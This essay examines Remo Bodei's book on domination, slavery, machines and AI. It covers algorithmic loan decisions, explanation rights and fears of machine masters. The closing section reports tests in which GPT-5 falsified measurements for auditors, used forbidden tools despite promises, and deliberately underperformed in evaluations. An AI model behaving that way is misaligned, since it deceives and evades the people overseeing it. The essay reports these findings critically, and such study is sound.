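# Remo Bodei on artificial intelligence, algorithms and human autonomy

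## The book and its history of slaves and machines

Remo Bodei (1938–2019) was an Italian historian of philosophy. Born in Cagliari, he went to Germany on scholarships and attended lectures by Ernst Bloch and Karl Löwith, according to Festivaletteratura's *Bodei, Remo*. He taught for decades in Pisa and later in Los Angeles. He published a study of Hegel's system in 1975 and later wrote about the passions, delusion, beauty and the idea of limits. His last book, *Dominio e sottomissione* ("Domination and submission"), subtitled "Slaves, animals, machines, Artificial Intelligence", came out in September 2019. He died on 7 November, according to an obituary by hegelpd (2019), a group of Hegel scholars in Padua.

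The book follows relations of command and obedience from the Greek battlefield to machines that learn from experience. Bodei approaches artificial intelligence through slavery, and much of what he says about algorithms depends on what he thinks a slave was.

Bodei worked on the book for most of his career. An unsigned synopsis, Sapienza Università di Roma's *Dominio e sottomissione* (2025), quotes him describing it as a project "periodically abandoned and taken up again" over decades. Arces (2020), in *Metamorfosi di un rapporto di potere asimmetrico*, a review for a journal of Roman law, traces it to the 1970s and to the short passage on lordship and servitude in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). In that passage, two self-conscious beings fight for each other's recognition. The one who is ready to die becomes the lord, and the one who gives in to save his life becomes the servant.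 But the lord gains little, because the recognition comes from someone he does not regard as an equal. The servant is the one who develops, because he has felt the fear of death and now has to discipline himself by working on things. Bodei first planned a volume on subordination between human beings, but the finished book is considerably wider in scope.

The book has five parts and sixteen chapters, according to the table of contents in the Spanish translation, Bodei's *Dominio y sometimiento* (2022). The first part deals with war and slavery, the second with freedom, animality and dignity, and the third with the civilisation of machines. The fourth part, chapters 12 and 13, is about artificial intelligence and is titled "And the Word became machine", a play on the Gospel of John. The fifth part, chapters 14 to 16, is about work, time and how to live. Arces counts six parts, but Rigotti (2019),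 in *Remo Bodei ha lasciato andare la gomena della vita*, calls the part on time the fifth and last. The AI chapters take up about thirty of some three hundred pages of text, which are followed by nearly 150 pages of notes.

Bodei's Spanish publisher, Alianza, offers the table of contents and the first eleven pages of the introduction, less than half of it, for free. For the rest, readers without the full book depend on Italian reviewers who quote him with page numbers. These include Arces and Baccelli (2020), who quote him in *Libertà nel lavoro e lavoro asservito*, a talk on the future of work.

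### The slave as an animate tool

Bodei begins by observing that bees and termites have rigid hierarchies, but only human beings stopped killing their defeated enemies and put them to work instead. One old etymology derives the Latin *servus* (slave) from *servare* (to preserve), because the captive keeps his life in exchange for obedience. Bodei treats slavery as the harshest form of servitude, the more general condition of dependence on another's will. He limits himself to "Western" culture and, instead of writing a full history, selects exemplary situations and joins them by a technique he compares to film editing.

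Aristotle has the largest role in the early chapters because he supplied the theory of slavery. In his account, humans differ from other social animals in having *logos*, the Greek word for both reason and speech, which lets them tell one another what is good and what is harmful. He thinks a slave has enough *logos* to follow instructions but not to run his own life, and therefore calls him an animate tool. Unlike a hammer, the slave understands orders and can use other tools, but he serves his master's purposes and is to his master what the body is to the soul.

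Bodei quotes the passage in the *Politics* where Aristotle explains why masters need slaves. Aristotle writes that if every instrument could do its job on command, or by anticipating what was wanted, master builders would need no labourers and masters no slaves. Shuttles would weave and plectrums would play the lyre by themselves, like the legendary statues of Daedalus or the tripods of Hephaestus, which walked into the gods' assembly unaided. Aristotle did not expect this to happen. Fussi (2020), in *La schiavitù e la sua giustificazione*, reads the passage as a fantasy that confirms the rule that masters need slaves. Arces reports that, in Bodei's reading, Aristotle thought slavery could end only if the nature of things were turned upside down.

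Bodei suggests that Aristotle may have taken the idea from a dialogue in *The Beasts*, a comedy by Crates of Athens, who wrote in the generation before Aristophanes. In it, someone promises that utensils will come when called, bread will knead itself, fish will grill itself, and the soap jar will arrive on request with the sponge and the sandals. Arces adds that the dialogue now reads like a forecast of home automation.

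Aristotle makes two arguments for slavery, which Fussi's article helps to distinguish. The first is that somebody has to do the weaving so that others are free for politics. The second is that some people are by nature fit only to obey. Self-moving looms would answer the first argument but not the second, because a society could own all the machines it wanted and still believe that some of its members were born to take orders. This distinction matters for everything Bodei goes on to say about technology.

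The argument that slavery is natural was already contested in its own time. The rhetorician Alcidamas held that nature had made no one a slave, as Baccelli recalls in another essay. Fussi points to an internal difficulty, which is that hearing an order and carrying it out already takes reason, and some slaves were teachers far better educated than their owners. Aristotle even allowed that a master could be friends with a slave, though only "as a man", which undermines his case. Bodei sees the weakness too. In his reading, Aristotle's nature resembles a bad doctor who sometimes gets the doses wrong, putting a slavish mind in a free man or the reverse. Taken seriously, the theory would require many masters and slaves to change places, even though it was built to defend the existing order.

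Fussi disagrees with Bodei about courage. Bodei holds that for Aristotle war originally divided the free from the enslaved. The free were those who conquered their fear in battle or killed themselves rather than submit. This reading would trace a continuous idea from Greece through Roman law to Hegel's servant. The evidence is a proverb Aristotle cites, that whoever cannot face danger is already the slave of his attackers. Fussi answers that Aristotle is explaining there why a state must be strong in war if it wants to enjoy peace, and says nothing about what a beaten soldier should do. On Aristotle's view a coward may deserve slavery, but it does not follow that every slave was a coward, and Bodei's thesis cannot account for the women and children enslaved in war who had never fought.

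Fussi seems to have the stronger argument. It weakens Bodei's case only slightly, though, because his later comparison between slaves and machines rests on the idea of the slave as an animate tool, which has nothing to do with bravery. He also did not admire the ideal of freedom won by defying death. Borsari (2020), in *Natura e animalità*, quotes him calling it heroic, sacrificial and "substantially aristocratic".

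Aristotle's doctrine was still influential in sixteenth-century Spain, where theologians and jurists argued over whether the peoples of the Americas were slaves by nature. The chief opponents in this debate were Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and Bartolomé de Las Casas. One common position treated the Indians as children who had to be educated into civilisation, by force if necessary. Bodei finds the first theory of human rights in these disputes, and in the same texts the seeds of colonialism and "humanitarian" war. Philosophers' opinions about who had enough reason to govern himself then affected an enormous number of people. Rigotti gives the usual estimate of 12 to 17 million Africans shipped across the Atlantic.

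### From trick to science to factory

Ancient engineers built automata that used compressed hot air to make wooden doves fly and temple doors swing open, mostly to amuse or awe people. Bodei identifies the vertical-wheeled water mill of the late Roman Republic as the first automatic device with a directly economic use. It spared slave women the work of grinding grain by hand.

Slavery was part of the reason for the delay. Fussi quotes Bodei's remark that ancient states went to war largely to get unpaid labour, and that this left them with little interest in machines to replace it. So Aristotle's conditional was circular in practice. Masters needed slaves because tools did not work by themselves, and since they had slaves, hardly anyone tried to build such tools.

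Contempt for mechanics also played a part. The Greek word for a machine, *mechane*, meant cunning or a trick. A lever that let a weak man shift a boulder seemed to cheat nature, so mechanics had no place among the sciences, and the people who practised it ranked below those who practised the liberal arts. Galileo changed this by showing that a lever does not cheat nature, because it gains force only by losing distance. To lift a heavy load with a small effort, the hand has to travel further than the load does. The benefit of a machine is that it lets people replace costly human and animal effort with something cheaper. Once engineers could calculate how a machine would work, they could design it on paper and know that it would run, and mechanics became, in Bodei's word, "rational".

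Simoncini (2022) disputes so clean a break, arguing in *Triste animal metaphysicum* that even the most advanced modern technology has never stopped being *mechane*, provided one remembers that there are many kinds of cunning. Bodei is closer to this view than he seems, because he also uses the word "cunning" for Galileo's machines, though for him their cunning lies in saving energy rather than fooling nature.

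Bodei's boldest and least secure historical claim is that the first Industrial Revolution practically eliminated slavery, which had become economically useless. Arces writes more cautiously that machines made mass slavery less and less worthwhile, along a path full of contradictions. According to the Sapienza Università di Roma synopsis, Bodei himself describes how the work of slaves on American cotton plantations grew more murderous in the industrial age. Slavery ended in the United States through a civil war, and in Saint-Domingue through the revolt that began in 1791 and led to the state of Haiti. Susan Buck-Morss has argued that this revolt inspired Hegel's pages on lord and servant, a thesis that Maurer (2022) discusses, and Bodei includes Haiti in his chapter on the slogan "Freedom or death!" He also cites the Global Slavery Index for 2018, which put the number of people still in slavery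 at 40.3 million. Machines probably weakened the economic case for slavery in many trades, but rebels, armies and legislators were needed to abolish it.

Machines also harmed free workers. Craftsmen had relied on their own manual knowledge, but factory owners split their work into simpler and simpler movements until machines could perform them faster and more exactly. Workers were left to mind the machines and keep up with their pace. During the Luddite riots, English law made breaking a loom punishable by death. According to the synopsis, Bodei considers the wage worker in some ways worse off than the slave, who could at least work a little slowly and count on being fed. The wage worker was free, but his own needs made him work harder than any overseer could.

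Bodei returns here to Aristotle. The knowledge of ends and means now belongs to capital, an impersonal master, and the worker serves it as an animate tool. Once a machine can replace him, nobody will buy his labour. Much of this vocabulary is Marx's, and it captures something real about the rhythm and insecurity of work, but it goes too far as a comparison of whole lives. A slave owner could break up a slave's family whenever it suited him, as Fussi notes of Greece, but no factory master had that right over his workers.

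All these machines replaced muscle. On Bodei's account, an "intelligent" machine also had to take over what Leibniz called blind thoughts, which means reasoning with symbols by rule, without attention to their meaning. Reason, will and imagination, which people had thought exclusively theirs, have now "emigrated" out of living bodies. Bodei calls this a transfer of human faculties, and it reopens the question Aristotle had closed. Tools have begun to work by themselves, and some people fear that they will become the masters.

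### Freedom as having no master

Bodei also thinks the history of slavery can help recover what freedom meant. From Roman law until at least Locke, a free person was *sui iuris*, under his own authority, meaning he depended on no one else's will and belonged to no master. Bodei argues that the idea has become vague since slavery ended, and that people now tend to equate freedom with the absence of outside interference or take it for granted.

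A slave whose owner is kind or lazy may never be given an order. He is free by the modern notion of freedom, because nobody interferes with him, but by the older notion he is as much a slave as ever, because the owner could change his mind at any time. Someone who forgets the older notion will have trouble seeing what is wrong with comfortable dependence.

Bodei explains this forgetting through the history of slavery. The people who worked out the concept of freedom lived in slave societies and saw its opposite every day. Aristotle owned slaves. Locke, the "noble father" of liberalism, legislated on slavery in the colony of Carolina and thought it just, especially for Black people. Bodei argues that "having no master" was a precise and urgent thing to say when masters were a legal category, and became less so when they no longer were. He does not use these thinkers' ties to slavery to discredit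 the idea of freedom.

Bodei calls absolute autonomy unreachable in his discussion of Elias Canetti, who compared commands to thorns that stay in the flesh of those who obey them. In the passage Borsari quotes, Bodei says people become relatively autonomous by growing conscious of what binds them. This standard is modest, but it takes continual effort, and Bodei was not sure that people would make that effort.

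Bodei's doubts in the introduction are as much about politics and psychology as about technology. Citizens of modern democracies won their autonomy and equality late, after millennia in which most power ran from the top down. Many of them have now lost confidence in the future, and Bodei sees signs in many countries that they are choosing less rationally and that their judgment is getting worse. He recalls Freud's description of the intellect as feeble, the plaything and tool of our drives and emotions. If Freud was right, people might lose the capacity to govern themselves without any master taking it from them. Bodei leaves open whether the autonomy individuals have gained in today's democracies will last.

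## Algorithms that judge and decide for people

Aristotle's slave was useful because he understood orders, which no tool of the time could do. Bodei's two chapters on artificial intelligence trace how tools acquired something like that ability. They start with thought leaving the body and reason becoming a physical object, then turn to machines that learn from experience, and finally to machines that decide. *Slaves or masters?*, Fondazione Pirelli's short notice of the book, quotes the question Bodei uses to introduce this sequence. Playing on the Gospel of John, he asks what "decisive transformations" people should expect if the *logos* became a machine instead of flesh.

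### From blind thoughts to learned rules

In Arces's account, Bodei shows that the long-held assumption that thinking needs a living thinker is failing as people learn to build thought into lifeless objects. One of his examples is the 3D printer. An engineer saves an idea for a hinge as a file, and the printer makes the hinge without a craftsman touching the material. Chuck Hull built the first such printer in 1984, twenty years after Primo Levi imagined something similar in two short stories. Bodei thinks that once machines also have sensors, the old division between *logos* and making starts to break down. In Aristotle's household, the master did the reasoning and the slave did the manual work, and a machine that does some of both no longer fits that arrangement.

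Bodei writes that minds form from childhood within relationships that include external tools and supports, in a passage quoted in *Introduzione*, Mezzetti's opening essay in a volume on AI and law. His statement that human faculties have "emigrated" can therefore mislead, because it can suggest that thinking once took place entirely inside the skull. People have counted with pebbles and remembered with notebooks for thousands of years, so the transfer of faculties has to mean more than using external aids. The difference seems to be that a calculator works out a sum that a notebook would only store.

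A calculator can do that because much human reasoning already consists of what Leibniz called blind thoughts. To multiply 47 by 36 on paper, a person first multiplies 7 by 6, gets 42, writes down the 2 and carries the 4. Then 4 times 6 is 24, plus the carried 4 is 28, so the first row is 282. The second row, 47 times 30, is 1,410, and the two rows add up to 1,692. The person never pictures 1,692 things, or even 47. They only need to recognise ten digits and remember where each one goes. Because the rules involve only digits and positions, a set of toothed wheels can carry them out too, and Leibniz built a machine to do it.

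In a manuscript of 1685, Leibniz wrote that excellent men should not lose hours "like slaves in the labor of calculation". Bodei likewise describes the aim of mechanical calculation as freeing the mind for nobler tasks. This is the same argument Aristotle made about slaves, with a machine instead of a slave doing the work that would keep others from politics.

Carrying digits is safe because anyone who doubts the rule can find out why it works. Blind thoughts are riskier when the signs are words. Mezzetti notes that Leibniz connected blind thoughts with psittacism, or parroting, in which people repeat other people's phrases without examining them.

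Machines that learn from experience offer much less of this safety. Engineers do not write the rule themselves. They give a program thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts a large set of numbers until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. The finished rule may work well even though the people who trained it cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. According to the Sapienza Università di Roma synopsis, such computers do what the human mind took millions of years of evolution to learn. This overstates what a program that sorts loan applications does, but there is an important difference from Leibniz's machine, because the people in charge understood the rule it followed and may only partly understand a learned one.

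### Who refuses a loan

Bodei distinguishes machines that assist people from machines that can replace a person's presence, intelligence and will. Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. If a loan officer reads her file, looks at a computer's estimate and makes up his own mind, the machine has assisted him. If the bank's website refuses her within seconds, without anyone meeting her or reading her file, the bank has delegated the judgment to the machine. It has also done so if an officer reviews and signs every decision but has not overruled the computer in a year.

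Corchia (2026), in *La trappola dell'intelligenza artificiale tra mimesi imitativa e ideologia*, draws on the sociologist Ori Schwarz to describe a similar slide in everyday services. A shop's recommendations narrow the customer's options but still let her pick, whereas a subscription service that predicts what she wants and posts it to her removes the choice. Schwarz calls this "individuation without choice", because the service fits her closely although she has chosen none of it. Corchia fears that choice will gradually disappear from daily life. This forecast seems too strong for shopping, where the customer can cancel her subscription, an option she doesn't have when a bank refuses her.

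Suppose a model estimates that a loan applicant has an 8 per cent chance of defaulting, and the bank's managers have decided to refuse anyone above 6 per cent. They chose that limit because the bank earns 600 euros when a borrower repays and loses 9,400 when a borrower defaults, so it breaks even at a default risk of 600 / (600 + 9,400), or 6 per cent. At 8 per cent, it expects to lose 200 euros on the loan (0.92 × 600 − 0.08 × 9,400). If a public fund covered half of the bank's losses, the break-even point would rise to about 11 per cent, and the same applicant with the same score would get the loan. It is therefore misleading to say that the algorithm refused her, since the managers decided what losses to accept and the model determined whether her risk exceeded their limit.

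Few people can see this rule. The applicant knows only that the loan was refused, the loan officer sees the result, and the risk department knows the threshold. The firm that sold the model may keep its workings secret even from the bank.

If a credit agency confuses a loan applicant with somebody of the same name, the agency can blame the bank for relying on the score, and the bank can blame the agency for the data. A court could decide who is responsible, but first somebody has to notice the mistake. A bank discovers a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but it has no such way to discover that it rejected somebody who would have paid, so a machine that learns from the bank's experience can't learn from those rejections.

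The case fits the view of the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris that AI is a tool without purposes of its own. For Ferraris, animals have needs because they can go hungry or get hurt, while machines react according to their programs and have nothing at stake. Human beings combine an animal's needs with a vast stock of technical devices, and their purposes come from their animal side. Ferraris also argues in *Documanità* (2021) that digital devices would have nothing to record if people did not act in the world, a point De Ruvo discusses in *Dio, l'evento e l'algoritmo*. On this view, the will has not moved from people to machines, because the aim of making a profit belongs to the bank and not to its model.

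Ferraris seems to be right about the loan, whatever one thinks about more autonomous machines. But this is no comfort to the applicant, because if the machine has no purposes, every purpose behind the refusal belongs to some person, who doesn't have to defend it when the rule is secret.

The sociologist Elena Esposito also doubts that intelligence has moved into machines. In *Dall'Intelligenza artificiale alla comunicazione artificiale*, Esposito (2021) recalls that research on automatic information processing always aimed to reproduce human intelligence. In her view, this is the wrong way to understand what algorithms now do. They have become capable partners in communication, which does not require them to think. Translation programs improved greatly when engineers stopped trying to teach them grammar and let them find patterns in texts that people had already translated. A reader can learn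 something from the translation even if the program understands neither language. In the same way, the applicant learns something from the bank's refusal and changes her plans, even if nobody composed the message.

Esposito explains better than Bodei how blind thoughts can produce sensible answers. Much of the intelligence comes from the people whose texts and choices the algorithms reuse. Her account doesn't resolve his political worry, though, because a system can still reject applicants without understanding anything about them.

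De Ruvo objects to the philosophy he finds behind the sorting of people by data. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin both drew on Leibniz. Chaitin holds that the world consists of zeros and ones, that God is a programmer, and that a scientific theory is a program with fewer bits than the data it explains. Fredkin found it hard to believe that anything in the universe is accidental.

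De Ruvo answers that they adopted only half of Leibniz's view. Leibniz separated truths of reason, such as those of arithmetic, from truths of fact, which could have been otherwise. One can derive from definitions that 47 × 36 is 1,692, but not that a particular woman repays her loan. This criticism does not apply to Bodei, because he borrows Leibniz's account of reasoning with symbols, not a theory that the universe is a computer.

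De Ruvo thinks the mistake harms people. A system might assign one person with characteristics A, B, C, D and E and another with A, C, E, G and I to the same type, X. It would then treat them as interchangeable. He adds that people spend so much time online among others of their type that they may come to see themselves as the system classifies them.

The reduction to a type describes the applicant's position well. If the model is accurate, about 92 of every hundred people with her score would repay, but the bank refuses them all. However, the same figure weakens De Ruvo's claim that the harm comes largely from a deterministic philosophy. A forecast of an 8 per cent risk of default allows for either outcome, and a banker can use it without knowing Fredkin's ideas. Lenders also sorted people into types on paper long before they used computers.

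### Secret rules and the right to an explanation

Politically, Bodei worries about who owns the rules. Companies and governments collect enormous amounts of data about people and use it to predict their actions. According to the Sapienza Università di Roma synopsis, the rules are secret and belong to a few, who are therefore a danger to democracy. Mezzetti, citing the book, describes an oligarchy that keeps algorithms and databanks to itself while everyone else stays ignorant.

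A company's secret rule about who gets credit, work or news threatens democracy in a way that many other company secrets don't, because it governs people's lives much as a law does. Citizens can criticise a law and vote against the politicians who passed it, but they can't do either with a rule they have never seen.

One section of Bodei's chapter is titled "The new hidden powers", which will remind Italian readers of the political philosopher Norberto Bobbio. Bobbio described democracy as the exercise of public power in public, and counted the survival of "invisible power" among its broken promises. In *The Future of Democracy* (1984), he remarked that computers let a democratic government know more about its citizens than any ancient despot could.

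Bodei's idea of hidden powers is obviously close to Bobbio's, but there is little evidence that he borrowed it. In the introduction, he quotes Bobbio's argument that democracy is subversive because it reverses the origin of power, which had always flowed from the top down. Rigotti links the two men through their shared view that human rights are historical demands and not facts of nature. Neither passage is about secrecy, so Bobbio is a likely but unproven source for the idea.

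European law has begun to require companies to explain some of these rules. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed that its method was a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

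Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a related right for people seriously affected by decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation that used the system, here the bank, for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Under the Act's original timetable, this right has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but it would postpone the provisions that determine which systems count as high-risk, and Article 86 is of little use without them. A borrower refused credit in the meantime can rely more safely on data protection law.

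This kind of explanation could help her a good deal. She would only need to hear that the limit was 6 per cent, that her score was 8, and that the score included a debt that is not hers, without inspecting every number in the model. This fits Esposito's view of algorithms as partners in communication, since people explain their decisions to one another without showing how their brains work. But an explanation given to one borrower cannot show whether the bank turns down a whole district. Somebody has to examine the rule and its results across all applicants to find that out, and Bodei's worry about hidden power applies mostly at this level.

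Bodei's warning about secret rules seems stronger when the rules are used to make decisions than when they are used to persuade. A bank can refuse a loan without changing anybody's mind. The owners of secret rules might also use them to change what people think, for instance by selecting what millions of people read, but this works only if the readers are convinced.

### Losing the habit of judging

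Delegation may also weaken the people who do it. Bodei wanted workers to stay in charge of the new technologies so that they would not become "stupid prostheses of intelligent machines", a phrase Mezzetti quotes from Bodei's argument for lifelong education.

Some evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started to use a system that marks suspected polyps on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the system in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies,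 so inexperience does not explain the drop.

A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without the system, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study makes loss of skill a serious possibility, but it does not establish how much of the decline came from that loss.

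Professional Go players, by contrast, made significantly better decisions after Go programs had surpassed the best humans. Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using a strong Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves tended to be good.

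The difference is probably due to when the help arrives. Go players study with a program but choose their moves alone in tournaments, where consulting it is forbidden. The doctors' system marked the polyp while they were looking, so they could get used to waiting for the mark. Go players also find out within hours whether they have won, while a doctor may never learn about a polyp he missed. The loan officer is closer to the doctor in both respects, because the score is already on his screen when he opens the file and he rarely hears what became of the people he turned away.

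## Whether machine servants could become masters

In his introduction, Bodei lists problems brought by machines that can learn, including technological unemployment, the decline of the permanent job, and the question of whether robots and computers "will end up dominating us, as some fear", and turning people into their slaves. Bodei does not say that he shares this fear. He calls the new technologies a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for a drug that can cure or poison.

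Slavery to machines could mean several things. Machines might acquire purposes of their own and impose them on people. People might become unable to manage without machines, even if the machines had no purposes of their own. Or machines might remain fully obedient and give their owners power over everyone else.

Bodei is most certain about the danger from the machines' owners. He warns about secret rules and about capital as an impersonal master. According to the Sapienza Università di Roma synopsis, he also remarks that today's tyrannies rest on the conquest of nature through science and technology, and that a modern tyrant readily frees workers, emancipates women and weakens the authority of families. People may not recognise such a ruler as a master because he gives them so much of what they want. Bodei treats dependence on machines as a danger that education might avert, and he leaves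 open whether machines with a will of their own could dominate people.

Arces reports that Bodei rejects the "abstruse dichotomy" between catastrophism and technological fetishism, and that the book ends by inviting readers to rethink what it means to depend on others. Bodei thinks that machines no longer fit Aristotle's model of the slave who merely submits to his lord, but that does not by itself make them masters.

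Bodei even imagines that machines could make people less inclined to dominate one another. Borsari describes a thought experiment in which Bodei supposes that machines meet everyone's basic needs, then asks whether anything would still force people to fight over scarce resources. Arces senses in Bodei a barely hidden confidence that nothing would.

The experiment works only if everyone gets a share of what the machines produce. In *Los cíborgs de Aristóteles* (Letras Libres, 2025), the philosopher Dardo Scavino recalls that thinkers from Marx to Bertrand Russell looked forward to a world in which machines did the work, provided that these artificial servants served everybody equally. They therefore wanted the machines to become common property. Scavino thinks AI strengthens their case, because a translation program can learn from translators' texts and then put those translators out of work.

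### How a tool could acquire a will

Rigotti describes how the reversal might happen, though she too puts much of it as questions. Tools have already acquired intelligence. Some people expect them to acquire a will as well, once they reach the "singularity", when machines surpass human intelligence and keep improving themselves. The machines would then replace human beings instead of assisting them. They might go on to control people's bodily movements, as Thomas Aquinas said a master controls those of his slave. Rigotti asks whether people would still be free to disobey.

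Aristotle's theory would make the prospect of machine masters worse. Rigotti quotes the maxim that it is in the nature of things for the superior to command the inferior, and anyone who accepts it would have to accept a more intelligent machine as a rightful master. Someone who rejects Aristotle's defence of slavery can deny that the machine would have a right to command, but it could still command without one, as slave owners did.

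Aquinas's own account is less bleak than the comparison suggests. In the *Summa Theologiae* he says that a master moves his slave by giving commands, but that the slave, unlike a tool, also moves himself by his free will. Aquinas quotes Seneca's view that the master owns the slave's body while the mind remains free. On this account a slave can always refuse, if he is willing to suffer for it.

A warehouse worker whose headset tells him which shelf to walk to next is already in a similar position. He could take the headset off, but he would probably lose his job. As Scavino notes in Letras Libres, Aristotle thought slaves could understand instructions but not give them, and now a device can instruct a worker. But the headset has no will, and the worker is obeying the company that bought it. A machine can therefore direct people's movements without any of the changes Rigotti imagines, and her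 reversal adds something new only if the machine also sets the purpose.

Bodei includes the will among the faculties that have moved out of living bodies, and Borsari quotes him on devices with a "capacity for autonomous decisions". Bodei can still leave open whether machines will dominate anyone, because a transferred will was somebody's to begin with. When a captain sets a course for Genoa, the autopilot holds it all night, making thousands of small corrections that nobody ordered, but the aim of reaching Genoa is still the captain's. The ship would have a will of its own only if it headed for a port that no one had chosen.

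### Spinoza and the causes of wanting

Bodei's view of the human will makes the difference between people and machines less obvious. In the introduction he asks what now threatens Locke's idea of freedom. He starts from a hypothesis he accepts, that Spinoza was right to say "we are not free because we do not know the causes" of what we want. Spinoza usually described people's belief that they are free as an illusion. In a letter of 1674 he imagined a thrown stone that becomes conscious in flight. Knowing only that it was striving to keep moving, the stone would believe it flew because it wanted to. He wrote that people think themselves free in the same way.

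If Spinoza is right, human choices have causes, just as engineers cause what a machine does, so being caused does not distinguish machines from people. Bodei also approves of Spinoza's remark that human beings are not an empire within an empire, meaning that they are part of nature and obey its laws. Borsari reports that Bodei uses the remark against human arrogance towards animals. It would count equally against the idea that the human will is a kind of miracle.

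The philosopher Maurizio Balistreri suggests in *Filosofia e Robotica. Introduzione* (2020) that machines might count as free if freedom means pursuing what one wants without interference from other people. On this view, it would not matter that a machine cannot determine its own will, because people do not generally know the causes of their desires either.

This argument depends on the definition of freedom that Bodei found too thin. On the older definition, a free person has no master, so a machine is not free even when nobody interferes with it, because its developer can retrain it to pursue something else. Slave owners did not have this power to rewrite what a slave wanted, though they could punish him for what he did.

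Spinoza's example also assumes that the stone is conscious and strives for something, the two things most in doubt about machines. His argument that human will has causes too removes one supposed difference between human and machine will, but it gives no reason to think that a machine wants anything.

### Robots that obey too well

If people give machines their purposes, choosing those purposes carefully might seem enough to keep machines as servants. Bodei discusses an ethics for machines in his chapter on machines that decide, and Arces reports that he recalls the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Asimov published three laws in 1942. A robot must not harm a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. In 1985 he added a fourth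 law, ranking above the rest, that forbids a robot to harm humanity or let humanity come to harm.

The second law demands of a robot the obedience that Aristotle expected of a slave. Arces describes the fourth law as an added precaution, but it gives the robot far more authority. To protect humanity, the robot must first decide what is good for humanity, which is a ruler's job, and it may then overrule or even injure the person who gives it orders.

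Balistreri objects that the original three laws are too general to be much use. Suppose a man recovering from a heart attack asks his care robot for a glass of wine. The robot has to obey him and also protect him from harm, but the laws don't specify how small a risk counts as harm. Somebody has to interpret them for each case, and a robot that applies them rigidly may make the wrong choice.

Balistreri also describes what might happen if robots took the laws literally. They might stop people from doing anything at all, because people who do less hurt themselves less. They might even damage people's brains to reduce their pain. These robots would dominate people by following a human instruction to the letter, without rebelling or acquiring a will of their own. The picture of a slave revolt leaves out this possibility.

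As an alternative, he considers building robots with a virtuous character, so that they could judge particular cases. But it would be hard to know when such a robot had become a reliable judge. If it seemed reliable, people would defer to it and have fewer occasions to use their own moral sense, much as doctors may lose skills they no longer practise. Balistreri worries that a robot might then recommend a crime, deliberately or by mistake, to people who could no longer recognise it as one.

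### Whether the fear is a distraction

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher who works on the ethics of digital technology, thinks talk of machine masters distracts people from real problems. He considers an ultraintelligent machine possible only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. An earthquake in Japan is possible in a much stronger sense, because there is evidence that earthquakes happen there. He thinks the serious danger is that people will misuse machines that understand nothing, and he finds it immoral to speculate about film plots while billions of people lack safe drinking water.

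A newer version of this argument, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), ranks the risks of AI by the evidence for them. It classes lost jobs and the concentration of power as observable, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals as speculative. It also says that the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, has gone sixty years without empirical support.

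This agrees with Bodei as advice about priorities, since he was more confident that owners have power than that robots would seek it. It has held up less well as a forecast. In 2022 Floridi could still point out that no program had passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Passing the test does not prove intelligence, as Floridi had said, but he can no longer cite programs' failure to pass it as evidence of how little machines have advanced.

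His claim that machines have no intelligence at all has also met resistance in Italy. A review in Doppiozero reports that a writer named Paolucci disputes it, using the game of Go as an example. People watching a Go program thought its moves were senseless because they could not find their own kind of order in them, but the program went on to defeat the world champion.

Floridi now describes AI as a new kind of agency. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, he holds that these systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding or intending anything. This describes the warehouse headset well, and perhaps much more capable systems too. But it weakens his earlier reassurance, because a machine that can do useful things without intent can also do harm without it, and people who fear that harm do not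 have to show that the machine is intelligent.

Other writers want to change the picture of the robot as a servant. Schnapp (2020), in *a critique of humanoid robotics*, recounts a talk he gave at the philosophy festival in Modena that Bodei helped create. In his account, people build the robot as a slave or a toy, then come to fear it as a rival or a replacement. Schnapp advises people to stop understanding robots in human terms. This is easier to do with a machine that has arms and legs than with a program that writes, because the program has learned from human texts and will sound human whatever shape its makers give it.

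The political philosopher Roberto Esposito has proposed seeing the robot as an ally. The word suits a machine that people work alongside, but an ally normally has interests of its own and can change sides. Esposito is therefore either assuming that the robot has a will or using "ally" as a friendlier name for a tool.

### What AI systems have done against their operators' wishes

Some AI systems have acted against their operators' wishes, at least in tests. Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations. It also broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and sometimes did badly on purpose in an evaluation to keep its capabilities.

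The goals the testers wrote into its instructions significantly influenced this behaviour. The model therefore looks less like a rebel than an overzealous servant who lies to the inspector because his master told him that only the results matter.

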